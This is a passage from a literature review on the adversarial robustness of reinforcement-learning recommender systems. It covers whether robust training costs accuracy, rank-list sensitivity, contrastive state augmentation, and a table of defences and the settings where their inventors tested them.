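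Evidence from recommenders is mixed on whether robust training reduces accuracy. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review, says that adversarial training balances accuracy against robustness and may not achieve the best possible level of either, and that the strength of the noise is difficult to control. *FINEST* (2024), which aims to keep whole ranked lists stable, notes that some methods adapted for this purpose may predict the next item less accurately. But another survey, *Robust Recommender System* (2023), describes a theoretical analysis of how adversarial training can improve both robustness and overall performance.

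Some insensitivity to small changes in the data is desirable. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh et al., 2022) shows that removing a single interaction from the training data can drastically change the recommendations for every user. The new recommendations cannot all reflect changes in users' tastes.

Ren, Ren and colleagues (2023) ran the most relevant experiment on a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, in *Contrastive State Augmentations for Reinforcement Learning-Based Recommender Systems*. They train the value function to give similar estimates for each state and altered versions of it. They also train the recommender to represent versions of the same state similarly and states from different sessions differently, which may help it keep responding to real differences. They report better recommendations on two public datasets, one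 of them from a shopping platform, and in a simulation.

This suggests that mild smoothing need not reduce accuracy, although the second part may account for some of the gain. The altered states were not attacks, so the results do not measure how much robustness the method adds. Average accuracy can also stay high when the recommender adapts slowly to new tastes, if most users in the test data keep their old ones. A direct test would select users whose purchases change abruptly and count how many clicks the recommender needs to adapt.

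### Tests on recommenders

None of the three main approaches was tested by its inventors on a recommender. The work on recommenders either leaves out attacks on the state or detects them without making the policy more robust.

| Defence | Where its inventors tested it |
|---|---|
| Penalty on policy changes, Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Atari games and simulated robots |
| Policy smoothing, Kumar and colleagues | Atari games and simple control tasks |
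| S-DQN and S-PPO, Sun, Gao and Weng | Atari games and continuous control tasks |
| A3B, Belaire and colleagues | Atari games, simulated robots and simulated driving |
| Altered states in training, Ren and colleagues | Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, without attacks |
| Detector, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Dynamic Recommender Systems* | PGPR, with attacks on its state |

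Adversarial training is common in other recommenders, but it usually protects against changes other than direct edits to the recommender's state. *Robust Recommender System* divides it into methods that perturb the model's parameters and methods that add harmful user profiles to the training data. *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that mistaken clicks are a more realistic threat than direct changes to embeddings. A recommender that handles mistaken clicks well may still fail when an intruder edits its state.
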